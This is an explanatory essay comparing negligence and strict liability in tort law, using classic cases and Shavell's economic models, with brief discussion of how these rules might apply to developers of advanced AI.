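# Strict liability and negligence as tools for governing dangerous new technologies

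## How negligence and strict liability work

Negligence and strict liability are the two main rules courts use to decide whether someone who accidentally harmed another person must pay for it. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person would take given the risk and the cost of reducing it. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused even if it took those precautions. Both rules are part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue for money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, although legislatures now amend it more often.

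Negligence is the default rule and applies to almost any activity that endangers people or property, including activities no legislature has yet considered. Strict liability applies to a shorter list of activities, and lawmakers have argued over what to include each time a dangerous technology has arrived, from reservoirs and explosives to nuclear reactors and, most recently, the most capable AI models.

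### One accident, four things to prove

A person who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). This is a far lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, which reached the English Court of Exchequer in 1863, a man sued a Liverpool flour dealer after a barrel of flour fell from an upper window of the dealer's shop and hit him as he walked past. He was helpless for a fortnight and remembered nothing of the blow.

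Duty is usually easy to establish when the injury is physical. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, which a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty doesn't depend on a contract: in *Byrne v. Boadle*, the pedestrian had bought nothing from the flour dealer, but the dealer still owed him care. Chief Baron Pollock wrote that people who keep barrels in a warehouse have a duty "to take care that they do not roll out".

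Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, and the pedestrian struggled to prove it. One witness had not seen the barrel until it struck. Another saw it falling but did not know why. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of any evidence of carelessness, though the jury had set damages at £50 in case a higher court disagreed. The pedestrian did not need to show what the dealer was thinking, because the standard of care is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* illustrates this with a farmer whose hayrick was in danger of catching fire. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but held him liable because a reasonable person would have done better.

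To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's breach and that the connection between them was direct enough, which in practice usually means that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of injury. Both are easy to show for a falling barrel but harder for some other accidents. If two hunters carelessly fire in the same direction and a pellet hits a third hunter, the victim cannot prove who fired it. Most common-law courts outside the United Kingdom hold both shooters liable unless one can clear himself. With software, the victim may not even know whom to suspect. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

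Damage means an injury of a kind that courts will compensate, such as a broken bone or damaged property. Courts often do not compensate lost income or distress that occurs without physical injury or property damage.

Strict liability removes breach from this list but leaves causation and damage. If it had governed falling barrels, the pedestrian would have won by proving that the barrel came from the dealer's premises and hurt him, and nobody would have needed to know how it fell. Strict liability also changes the content of the duty. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry distinguishes a duty not to injure "full stop", which binds someone blasting with dynamite, from a duty not to injure negligently, which binds someone driving a car. Strict liability is still not automatic, because a claimant who cannot connect the injury to the defendant will normally lose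 under either rule.

### How courts decide what care was reasonable

The best-known answer comes from an American case about another cargo of flour. In January 1944 a tug crew in New York Harbor adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, and the row broke loose soon afterwards. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank. The federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

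Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it guarded against, discounted by the likelihood of that harm. Suppose a voyage carries a 1-in-200 chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $5,000. An owner who refuses to pay $2,000 for a watchman who would prevent that loss is negligent, and an owner who refuses to pay $8,000 is not, even if the accident then happens. In that second case the victim bears the loss.

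Hand put no numbers into his formula, and he ruled narrowly that, with barges constantly moving in a crowded wartime harbour, it was fair to require an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night. He also found that the attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored his protests, so his absence counted only towards the damage from the sinking. Properly applied, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the part of the expected loss it would prevent. It also requires an estimate of P. Harbour masters had plenty of experience on which to base one, but the makers of a technology without an accident record have much less.

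Courts often use trade custom as a shortcut for judging negligence, but Hand (1932) explained in *The T.J. Hooper* why custom cannot settle the matter. Two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, and four other tows had already taken shelter because of a milder forecast that morning. The two tugs missed the warning because their only radios were the captains' private sets, which were not working. Only one towing company on the coast routinely supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner argued, in effect, that it had followed common practice.

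Hand rejected the argument. He wrote that ordinary practice is usually sensible, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that the courts must in the end decide what care requires. A reliable radio was cheap and gave a lot of protection. Hand did not need so broad a statement to decide the case, because he also found that there was no settled custom about radios. Under this rule, falling below an industry's safety standards is strong evidence that a company was negligent, while meeting them is good evidence in its favour but does not guarantee that it will avoid liability. Medicine is the main exception, because courts generally judge doctors by the customary care in their profession.

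Van der Merwe and colleagues write that if a defendant broke a law designed to protect people like the claimant from the sort of harm that occurred, courts will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Complying with regulations is evidence of reasonable care, but unless a legislature has provided otherwise, a jury can still find that the defendant should have done more.

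### When only the defendant knows what happened

None of this helps a claimant who cannot find out what the defendant did. The Liverpool pedestrian had no access to the warehouse and did not know whether a rope had snapped or a workman had let go. The Court of Exchequer still ruled in his favour. Pollock reasoned that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that it would be "preposterous" to make the injured man call the dealer's own staff to prove it. The accident was itself evidence of negligence, and the dealer had to prove any facts to the contrary. Lawyers still use the Latin phrase from Pollock's opinion, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for this principle.

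Authorities disagree about how much the doctrine helps a claimant. Webb (2007), in *The Law of Falling Objects*, found that it had confused scholars and practitioners more than almost any other legal concept, with some authorities treating it as an inference and others as a presumption. An inference permits the jury to find negligence, while a presumption requires it to do so if the defendant offers no evidence in reply. Webb also records that some courts have shifted the burden of proof to the defendant. These differences matter most when neither side can explain the accident. If the jury is only permitted to infer negligence, a defendant with a good general safety record can still win. But a defendant who must disprove negligence without being able to say what went wrong will probably lose, which makes negligence almost the same as strict liability. AI developers could face this problem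 when they cannot fully explain why a model behaved as it did.

### Three kinds of strict liability

An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and stays highly risky even when people do it carefully. Storing explosives in a town is an example. Whoever carries out such an activity pays for the harm that its special danger causes. Courts have been slow to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous.

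Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products. An injured buyer or bystander has to prove that the product was defective when sold, but not that the seller was careless. For some kinds of defect, proving this is much like proving a lack of reasonable care, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues call this body of law a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards.

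Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong. An employer pays for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. *Byrne v. Boadle* was partly such a case. Nobody suggested that the dealer himself had dropped the barrel, but Pollock held him responsible for the acts of his servants.

| Basis of liability | What the claimant must prove, besides causation and damage |
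|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The defendant carried on the activity, and the harm came from the danger that makes it abnormal |
| Products liability | The defendant sold the product commercially, and it was defective when sold |
| Vicarious liability | The defendant's employee committed a tort in the course of the job |

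Only the second row requires no proof that something was wrong with a person's conduct or with a product. It helps to check which row people mean when they propose "strict liability" for a new technology, because what a claimant must prove differs a great deal between rows.

### Defences and damages

A defendant can reduce or defeat a claim by pointing to the claimant's own conduct. The most famous formula in negligence law began as a measure of a claimant's carelessness, because the owner of the *Anna C* was claiming for its own sunken barge. The owner had left the barge unattended, so it had to bear a third of the sinking damages and could recover only a third from each of the two other companies at fault. Older common law barred careless claimants from recovering anything. Most American states now reduce the award in proportion to the claimant's share of fault. People who knowingly accept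 a danger may also lose some or all of their claim, and a contract can sometimes limit what one party owes the other.

Another common defence is that a third party caused the harm. Courts tend to release a defendant if the third party misused its product in an unforeseeable way. When the misuse was foreseeable, the outcome is harder to predict. Some courts have allowed suits against manufacturers for leaving out reasonable safeguards, while others have shielded manufacturers, such as gun makers, partly because they thought such liability was socially undesirable.

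A successful claimant receives compensatory damages, which aim to put the claimant in the position he or she would have been in without the harm. They cover medical bills, repairs and lost earnings, and can include an amount for pain and suffering. In exceptional cases of egregious conduct, an American court may add punitive damages to punish and deter. These go to the claimant rather than the state, and the Constitution and state statutes limit their size. Punitive damages are very rare outside the United States.

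### Financial and emotional losses

In October 2015 an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles began a leak that lasted four months. About 15,000 people moved out of the surrounding neighbourhood. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company, including a martial arts school whose enrolment collapsed and never rebounded. None of them claimed physical injury or property damage, and the California Supreme Court rejected their claims. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Justice Cuéllar (2019) accepted that liability gives companies a reason to take account of the risks they create, but concluded that allowing claims for lost income based only on being near an industrial accident would leave courts with no workable place to draw the line. If the martial arts school could recover its lost income, its suppliers could argue that they should recover theirs, and so could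 the businesses that supply them.

The rule has exceptions, mainly where the defendant was carrying out a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. A woman who lost her inheritance because a notary botched a will could recover from the notary, and a restaurant could recover from a builder who finished its premises late. Courts limit claims for emotional harm for much the same reason. A California court refused in 1977 to let children sue for the loss of a disabled parent's companionship, because the parent's own parents, siblings and friends might then have brought similar claims.

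Switching to strict liability does not avoid these limits. In *Southern California Gas Co. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2017), the businesses near the gas leak had also pleaded strict liability for an ultrahazardous activity. The company raised the same objection to that claim as to the others, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the objection.

Scholars disagree about whether the rule on financial loss is sound. Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, defended it on the ground that one shop's lost customers usually spend their money at another, so society as a whole loses little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that this account has trouble explaining. If a careless driver wrecks the only bridge to an island, the island's shops cannot recover their lost sales. They could if they owned the bridge, even though their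 customers would still have gone elsewhere. A rival explanation fits the cases better. It holds that people have rights in their bodies and property, but no right that other people's property stay available to them. Harm from software is often financial or emotional, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) proposes widening the duty of care to cover such losses when an AI model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.

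### Regulation before harm and compensation funds after it

Tort law operates after an injury, whereas regulation operates beforehand. A legislature or agency sets safety rules, may require a licence, and can fine a company that breaks them even if nobody gets hurt. Agencies may fall behind a fast-moving technology or come under the influence of the companies they supervise, whereas courts judge each case on its facts, and one industry would find it hard to capture so many different courts. But lawsuits take years, most settle without a ruling, and no court can collect more than a company has. Some harms, such as election interference, injure nobody in a way that a tort court would recognise. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that if governments had to pick only one of the two for advanced AI, they should probably pick regulation, and that liability is best used as a supplement. That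 seems right for the largest harms, where damages would exceed what the company could pay, but it is less obvious for ordinary ones.

No-fault compensation funds are a third arrangement, sometimes confused with strict liability. Under strict liability, an injured person still sues a particular defendant, who pays because it caused the harm. A no-fault fund pays injured people from a common pool of premiums or taxes, usually on proof that the injury falls within the scheme, and often in exchange for their right to sue. New Zealand replaced negligence suits for personal injury with a public scheme, and almost every common-law country has done something similar for many workplace accidents. The case for funds goes back at least to the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1881 that tort suits are a very inefficient way to compensate people. Litigation uses up a great deal of money,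 and suits help only those victims whose injurer was at fault and could afford to pay. A fund removes the link between the harm and the party that caused it, unless its designers tie each company's contributions to its record.

### Which rule is fairer

Much of the debate over negligence and strict liability concerns incentives. An older argument concerns fairness and does not depend on how companies respond to either rule.

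The case for negligence rests on the idea that people should pay for wrongs and not for bad luck. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib holds that tort law exists to correct a wrong one person has done to another, so someone who took proper care but still caused harm has no wrong to correct. According to *The Failure of Universal Theories of Tort Law*, he regards strict liability as inconsistent with this principle and tries to show that the doctrines usually called strict are either extensions of fault or rules about the use of property. *Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a University of Pittsburgh doctoral dissertation, argues that liability without fault also fails to respect people as beings who choose, because they cannot predict when they will have to pay.

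The case for strict liability starts from who creates a risk and who benefits from it. George Fletcher's test is whether the risk is reciprocal. He argues that drivers expose one another to roughly equal dangers and can fairly be left to the negligence rule, but someone who imposes a risk that others do not impose in return owes compensation when it causes harm. Gregory Keating argues that an enterprise whose business predictably injures some people, however careful it is, should pay for those injuries as it pays its other costs, instead of leaving the cost with whoever happens to get hurt. Desai (2026), in *'Strict liability'*, applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes.

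Neither side's principle fits the law as it stands. The farmer with the hayrick did his best and still had to pay, so negligence tracks personal blame much less closely than its defenders' language implies. The complaint about predictability is also much weaker for a company that knows in advance it will pay for whatever its explosives do, and that may find this easier to plan around than a jury's later view of what was reasonable. It is hard to tell from Keating's argument where liability should stop. If bodily safety outweighs profit and convenience, bystanders would seem to be obliged to rescue strangers, which common-law courts do not require. His idea of enterprise liability influenced American judges in the second half of the twentieth century, especially in California, but that influence has largely faded. Fletcher's test works better for new technologies, at least while only a few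 firms impose the risk and most of the people exposed to it impose no comparable risk in return.

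## What each rule gives a company reason to do

Economists compare negligence and strict liability by working out how a company would behave if it knew which rule applied. Most of this work builds on *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell. The paper separates two decisions that affect how many accidents happen. The care level is how carefully a company does something each time, and the activity level is how much of it the company does. For a driver, speed is part of the care level and miles driven are the activity level. Shavell found that either rule can lead a company to take the right amount of care, but only strict liability also gives it a reason to limit the activity.

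He judged the rules by the benefits people get from an activity, minus what they spend on precautions and minus the harm from accidents. Who ends up paying does not change this total, so it does not account for fairness.

### Care

Suppose a company trucks a dangerous chemical through a town. An accident would cost the townspeople $1,000. On each run the company can take no care, moderate care or extra care.

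| Care on each run | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $10 | $10 |
| Moderate | $3 | 0.4% | $4 | $7 |
| Extra | $6 | 0.2% | $2 | $8 |

Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. In the notation of Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, with L for the loss, society wants the level of care x that minimises

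x + p(x)L

where x is what the care costs and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care. Moderate care is best here. Moving from no care to moderate care costs $3 and prevents $6 of expected harm, while moving on to extra care costs another $3 and prevents only $2. This is the Hand formula applied one step at a time. Even the best level of care leaves $4 of expected harm per run, because preventing more of it would cost more than it saved.

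Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the accidents, so its costs match the last column of the table and it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, it also chooses moderate care if the court correctly treats that as reasonable care. A company that takes moderate care spends $3 and owes nothing after an accident. A company that takes no care expects to pay $10 in damages. Extra care would cost $6 and bring no further protection from lawsuits.

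### Activity

The two rules differ once the company decides how many runs to make. Suppose it has four possible runs, which would earn it $12, $9, $5 and $2 before it pays for care or accidents. Each run costs the company and the town a combined $7, so only the runs that earn $12 and $9 are worth making. Together they produce a net gain of $7.

Under strict liability the company bears the full $7 cost of each run and makes exactly those two runs. Under negligence it pays $3 for care and nothing for accidents, so it also makes the run that earns $5. The company gains $2 from that run, but the townspeople bear $4 of expected harm, so the total gain falls from $7 to $5. The company expects a profit of $17 under negligence and $7 under strict liability, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for negligence even though strict liability is better overall.

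Prices produce the same result when a company sells to the public. Shavell reasoned that under negligence, taxi drivers in a competitive market who take proper care will charge fares that don't include the cost of the injuries they still cause to pedestrians. Fares are therefore too low, and people take too many taxis. Strict liability would add that cost to the fare, and some passengers would decide the ride was not worth it.

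This argument is weaker when the people at risk are the company's own customers. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning will treat it as part of a meal's price, so they will eat out the right amount under either rule. Diners who underestimate the risk will eat out too often under negligence. Strict liability corrects this because menu prices include the expected cost of poisoning, but it does so only for injuries that money can compensate. Townspeople who live beside a truck route don't buy the trucking service, so their knowledge of the risk doesn't limit the number of runs.

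A court could in principle declare the extra run negligent, but courts rarely do this. Shavell attributes this to a lack of information. A judge can decide whether a truck needed better brakes, but would have to know far more to decide how many miles someone should drive or how much an industry should produce. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* extends the point to the choice between safer and more dangerous ways of doing the same thing. A careful driver in an SUV puts other people at more risk than a careful driver in a small car, and a negligence rule does little to discourage people from choosing the SUV.

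The case made so far for strict liability depends on simplifying assumptions. *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, a textbook chapter, lists five: people act rationally in their own interest, no regulation limits the harm, nobody has insurance, injurers can pay in full, and lawsuits cost nothing. The trucking example also assumes that courts make no mistakes, that only the company can affect the risk, and that nobody gains from a run without paying for it. Dropping the assumption of perfect courts mostly strengthens the case for strict liability. Negligence does better if victims' behaviour strongly affects the risk, if outsiders benefit from the activity, or if the company cannot pay.

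### What courts need to know

Under strict liability a court needs to establish only causation and damage. Under negligence it must also know which precautions were available, what they cost, how much each would have reduced the risk, and which the company took. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that under a negligence rule companies will neglect any precaution that courts can't check. For example, a construction firm might keep using an old crane because it expects a victim would struggle to prove that the firm clearly needed a new one.

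Suppose moderate care on the chemical runs has two parts. Safety equipment costs $1 and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.7%, and staff training costs another $2 and lowers it to 0.4%. A court can inspect the equipment but cannot tell how well the company trained its drivers. Under negligence, the company buys the equipment and skips the training. Each run then costs it only $1, so it makes all four, for a net loss to society of $4. Under strict liability, it pays for the training, because spending $2 saves it $3 in expected damages. Shavell makes a similar point in his 1980 paper about research into safer technology. Unless courts treat such research as part of reasonable care, negligence gives companies too little reason to fund it. This is a serious drawback for a new technology, because the best precautions may not exist yet.

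Courts can also misjudge the precautions they do examine. If a court believed that every precaution cost three times its true price, moderate care would seem to cost $9 to prevent $6 of harm, and the court would not require it. The company could then take no care, make all four runs and owe nothing, and the net loss would be $12. If the court instead demanded extra care, the company would comply, because extra care costs $6, while moderate care plus paying for the accidents costs $7. The company would spend too much on care but make only two runs, and the net gain would be $5, the same as under the correct standard.

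The exact tie is a coincidence, but Shavell showed that a similar result holds under fairly weak assumptions. The best standard for a negligence court is somewhat stricter than the ideal level of care, since expensive precautions also discourage the activity. But if the court demanded care costing more than $7 a run, the company would ignore the standard, take moderate care and pay for its accidents, just as it would under strict liability.

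A company may also be unsure whether a court will judge its precautions correctly. Under negligence, a company that falls slightly short of reasonable care can owe for the whole accident, while one that just meets the standard owes nothing. Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, explains in *Liability Externalities and the Law* (2006) that this jump can lead people to take too much care. He thinks courts could reduce the problem by applying causation more rigorously. A trucking company that took no care would then owe only for the accidents that moderate care would have prevented, which comes to $6 a run instead of $10. Moderate care costs $3 a run, so the company would still take it.

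Shavell concludes that neither rule has systematically lower litigation costs. Strict liability lets more victims claim, which could mean more disputes, but each dispute is simpler because the parties don't have to argue about whether the company took reasonable care.

### When victims can also prevent accidents

Suppose the townspeople can protect themselves by staying clear of the road, which costs them $1 per run and halves the risk that remains after the company takes moderate care. Under negligence, they bear the remaining $4 of expected harm themselves, so they will spend $1 to save $2. Under strict liability, the company would compensate them for any injury, which removes their financial reason to take the precaution. A defence based on the victim's own carelessness can restore that reason, provided a court can find out what the victim did.

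The defence does not affect how often victims expose themselves to danger. Shavell describes pedestrians who cross the street carefully but walk more than they would if they had to bear their own losses. Under negligence, pedestrians walk the right amount but drivers drive too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can correct both problems, because drivers will drive the right amount only if they pay for all the harm, and pedestrians will walk the right amount only if they bear all of it themselves. A government could get closer by keeping negligence and adding a tax on driving, but that goes beyond liability.

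Courts therefore have to decide whose activity is more important to limit. Shavell used this to explain why strict liability applies to activities such as keeping wild animals. The owner is doing something distinctive and dangerous, while the neighbours are going about their ordinary lives, which the law has no reason to discourage.

In his 2018 article, Shavell argues that injurers' behaviour usually matters more than victims' behaviour. A blasting firm chooses its explosives, where to place them, how to train its workers and how to warn the neighbours, while the neighbours can do little except keep away. People also have a strong reason to avoid being maimed or killed, even if someone would compensate them. These arguments are convincing for explosions and chemical spills. Shavell accepts that they are weaker when only property is at risk. He presents them as intuitions about typical accidents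 and does not measure how victims behave.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

In the trucking example, the company's earnings were the only benefit of a run. Suppose that each run also gives other people a benefit worth $3 that nobody pays the company for, which economists call an external benefit. The run that earns $5 is now worth $8 in total and costs $7, so the company ought to make it. It will do so under negligence but not under strict liability, where it would earn $5 and pay $7. The total gain is $14 under negligence and $13 under strict liability.

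Negligence does better here because the company ignores some of the benefit to others as well as some of the harm, and the two errors offset each other. If the external benefit were $1, the run that earns $5 would still not be worth making, and strict liability would give the better result. If it were $4, equal to the remaining expected harm, negligence would lead to the right number of runs whatever each one earned.

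Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, builds a general theory on this idea. He thinks Shavell's account leaves open when injurers' activity should matter more than victims', and why courts shouldn't hold both sides strictly liable. In his theory, the choice of rule depends on how far people expose one another to similar risks and how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on outsiders. His 2006 article describes the resulting pattern, in which negligence usually governs activities whose external costs and benefits are roughly in balance, and strict liability governs those whose external costs far exceed their external benefits.

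Driving is his main example of balance. Like George Fletcher, he points out that drivers expose one another to similar risks, and he adds that traffic makes roads safer because robbers prefer empty ones. Protection from robbers seems a weak basis for a rule about modern driving, and the argument about equal risks does not cover pedestrians, who endanger drivers very little.

A benefit counts in this argument only if the company is not already paid for it. Hylton himself rejects the claim that medical care is so valuable that doctors deserve special treatment. Patients know that they are getting more than they pay for, and one could say the same of food. In the trucking example, the $12, $9, $5 and $2 already include whatever customers will pay for a run.

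Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, replies that governments should combine strict liability with subsidies. A subsidy of $3 per run would lower the company's net cost from $7 to $4, and the company would then make the run that earns $5. This is better in theory because it corrects each error separately, but it needs a legislature that can estimate the benefit and is willing to pay for it. A court choosing between two liability rules cannot create the subsidy, and if nobody else does, Hylton's argument for negligence still applies.

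### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too little money or insurance to pay the damages a court might award. Shavell explains that an injurer with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment like one for $30,000, because either would take everything it has. This weakens its reason to be careful under both rules, but more so under strict liability.

Let A be the most that the trucking company can pay after an accident, where A is less than $1,000. Under strict liability, a run without care costs it 0.01A in expected damages. A run with moderate care costs $3 + 0.004A. Moderate care is cheaper only if

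3 + 0.004A < 0.01A, which means A > 500

Under negligence, moderate care costs $3 and removes all liability, so the company takes it if

3 < 0.01A, which means A > 300

The threshold is lower under negligence because taking care saves a company its entire legal bill, while under strict liability it only makes the bill less likely. The effect on how much of the activity a company does can be just as large. The table shows this for companies with different amounts of money, treating each run separately.

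| Company can pay | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | No care, four runs, net loss of $12 | No care, four runs, net loss of $12 |
| $400 | Moderate care, three runs, net gain of $5 | No care, three runs, net loss of $4 |
| $600 | Moderate care, three runs, net gain of $5 | Moderate care, two runs, net gain of $7 |

Strict liability still gives the best result for the company with $600, even though that company could not pay the full cost of an accident. A company's inability to pay in full changes which rule is better only when it has between $300 and $500. Below $300, neither rule makes the company careful.

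The same arithmetic applies to a rich company whose victims often fail to collect, perhaps because they never learn who hurt them. Strict liability will lead the company to take moderate care only if victims collect after more than half of all accidents. Negligence will do so if victims collect after more than 30% of the accidents that careless companies cause.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort but does not use up money that could go towards damages, and he thought this simplification made little difference. Richard MacMinn disagreed in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002), finding that a judgment-proof company takes more care under strict liability if care costs money. Negligence keeps its advantage in the trucking example, because paying for care out of the same funds only lowers the strict-liability threshold from $500 to about $498. But MacMinn's result means this advantage does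 not always hold.

### Insurance and other remedies

Insurance could solve the problem, but companies with little money have little reason to buy it, because most of the premium would cover losses that their victims would otherwise bear. Under strict liability, the trucking company with $400 would spend $7 a run if it took moderate care and bought full insurance at a fair price. If it did neither, it would expect to lose only $4 a run.

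A government could make insurance compulsory. If insurers can observe how careful the company is, they will charge it $10 a run if it takes no care, $4 if it takes moderate care and $2 if it takes extra care. With the cost of care added, the totals are $10, $7 and $8, the same as in the first table. The company will then take moderate care and make two runs, however little money it has.

If insurers cannot observe care, compulsory insurance removes the company's reason to take any. The insurer will expect this and charge $10 a run, so only the run that earns $12 will go ahead, for a net gain of $2. That is better than the net loss of $4 that the company with $400 would produce without insurance, but worse than the net gain of $7 that the company with $600 would produce. Shavell notes that insurers can verify safety devices more easily than behaviour, such as how well a nuclear plant trains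 its operators. Some governments have worried enough about this effect to restrict liability insurance instead of requiring it, and the Soviet Union banned it altogether.

Lawmakers can let only companies with enough money engage in a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can keep out companies that should take part. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for the right to operate might not have $2 million in assets to show a regulator. Lawmakers can also extend a firm's liability to its parent company or another party with more money, which works best if that party can control what the firm does.

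Direct safety regulation does not depend on the company's wealth. If a regulator could make the company with $100 take moderate care, the company would make three runs instead of four, and a net loss of $12 would become a net gain of $5. It would still make the run that earns $5, because the regulation would not make it pay for most of the remaining harm.

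## Reservoirs, explosives and aircraft

The American category of abnormally dangerous activities grew out of an English dispute over a flooded coal mine. An activity can leave the category as its technology matures. For example, many American states once made aircraft owners pay for any damage their planes did on the ground, but most later abandoned the rule.

### The flooded mine

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. The site lay above disused mine shafts that earlier miners had filled with soil and rubbish. As the reservoir filled, the weight of the water broke through the shafts. The water ran along the old passages and flooded Thomas Fletcher's working mine.

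Fletcher could not easily sue the mill owners for negligence. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cairns, accepted that the engineer and contractor had been careless, but the owners had taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness in it. Vicarious liability would not normally have helped Fletcher either, because a client is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness.

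The first court to hear the case ruled against Fletcher, but a higher court unanimously disagreed, and the House of Lords upheld the higher court's decision. In the higher court, Justice Blackburn held that a person who brings something onto his land that would probably do damage if it escaped "must keep it in at his peril". If it escapes, he must pay for the natural consequences, unless the escape was the victim's own fault or perhaps an act of God. Blackburn thought the same principle covered cattle that eat a neighbour's corn and fumes that drift from an alkali works.

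Cairns agreed but added a limit. If water had gathered during the "natural" use of the land and run downhill into the mine, Fletcher would have had to build his own barrier. The mill owners were liable because they had put the land to a "non-natural use", by which Cairns meant bringing in water that would not otherwise have been there.

Later judges took "non-natural" to mean something closer to "unusual". Oxford University Press's definition for law students requires a special use of land that increases the danger to others, and excludes ordinary use. The difference matters for things like plumbing, which is artificial but ordinary. In a 1913 case, water overflowed from a fourth-floor bathroom and ruined a dealer's books two floors below, and the court refused to apply *Rylands*. According to Estates Gazette, the rule almost died out in twentieth-century England as courts took a broad view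 of what was natural.

### Dynamite

American courts split over *Rylands*. According to Shavell's 2018 article, Massachusetts and Minnesota soon adopted it, while New York, New Jersey, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania rejected it in the 1870s and 1880s. A New York court gave the usual reason in 1873, when it refused to hold a company strictly liable for a steam boiler explosion: "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads." By the early 1900s, though, most states had accepted some version of the *Rylands* rule.

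Blasting became the standard American example of strict liability, although New York limited that liability for a long time. Its highest court had earlier made canal builders pay, without proof of fault, when their blasting threw earth and stones against a house and knocked down part of the chimney. In 1893 the court confined that rule to blasts that threw something onto the claimant's land. Someone whose walls cracked from the shock alone had to prove negligence, even if the same blast had thrown a rock into the house next door.

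The court dropped this distinction in *Spano v. Perini* (1969), which Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints. Ann Spano owned a garage in Brooklyn. In November 1962 two contractors digging a tunnel for the city set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet away. She sued them for wrecking the building but did not try to show that they had been careless. The 1893 court had worried that strict liability would stop landowners from improving their property. Chief Judge Fuld answered that the court only had to decide whether the contractors or their neighbour should pay for the damage, since nobody was asking the contractors to stop blasting. He thought the contractors should pay, because blasting stays dangerous however carefully people do it.

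Spano still had to prove causation. The contractors' expert blamed the damage on poor maintenance, and Fuld sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the evidence.

By then the great majority of states applied strict liability to blasting. Maine's highest court adopted the rule later, in an opinion by Justice Silver, in a suit the Dyer family brought against a drilling and blasting company.

### Two tests for abnormal danger

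Courts usually take their test from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of American tort law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatements do not bind courts, but many courts adopt them. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second), from 1977, lists six factors:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property
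2. a likelihood that the harm will be great
3. the inability of reasonable care to eliminate the risk
4. how far the activity is from common usage
5. whether the place is inappropriate for it
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A court weighs these factors together, and an activity need not satisfy all of them. The first five support strict liability for blasting in a city. Explosives can do great damage even when experts handle them, few people use them, and a built-up district puts many neighbours within range. The sixth is harder to satisfy, because a city may badly need the tunnel. Fuld's reasoning suggests that this value should not matter, since a contractor doing valuable work can charge enough to cover the damage.

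Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, drops the sixth factor and reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Blasting meets both requirements. Common usage was only one of six factors in 1977, but now an activity in common usage stays under negligence however dangerous it is.

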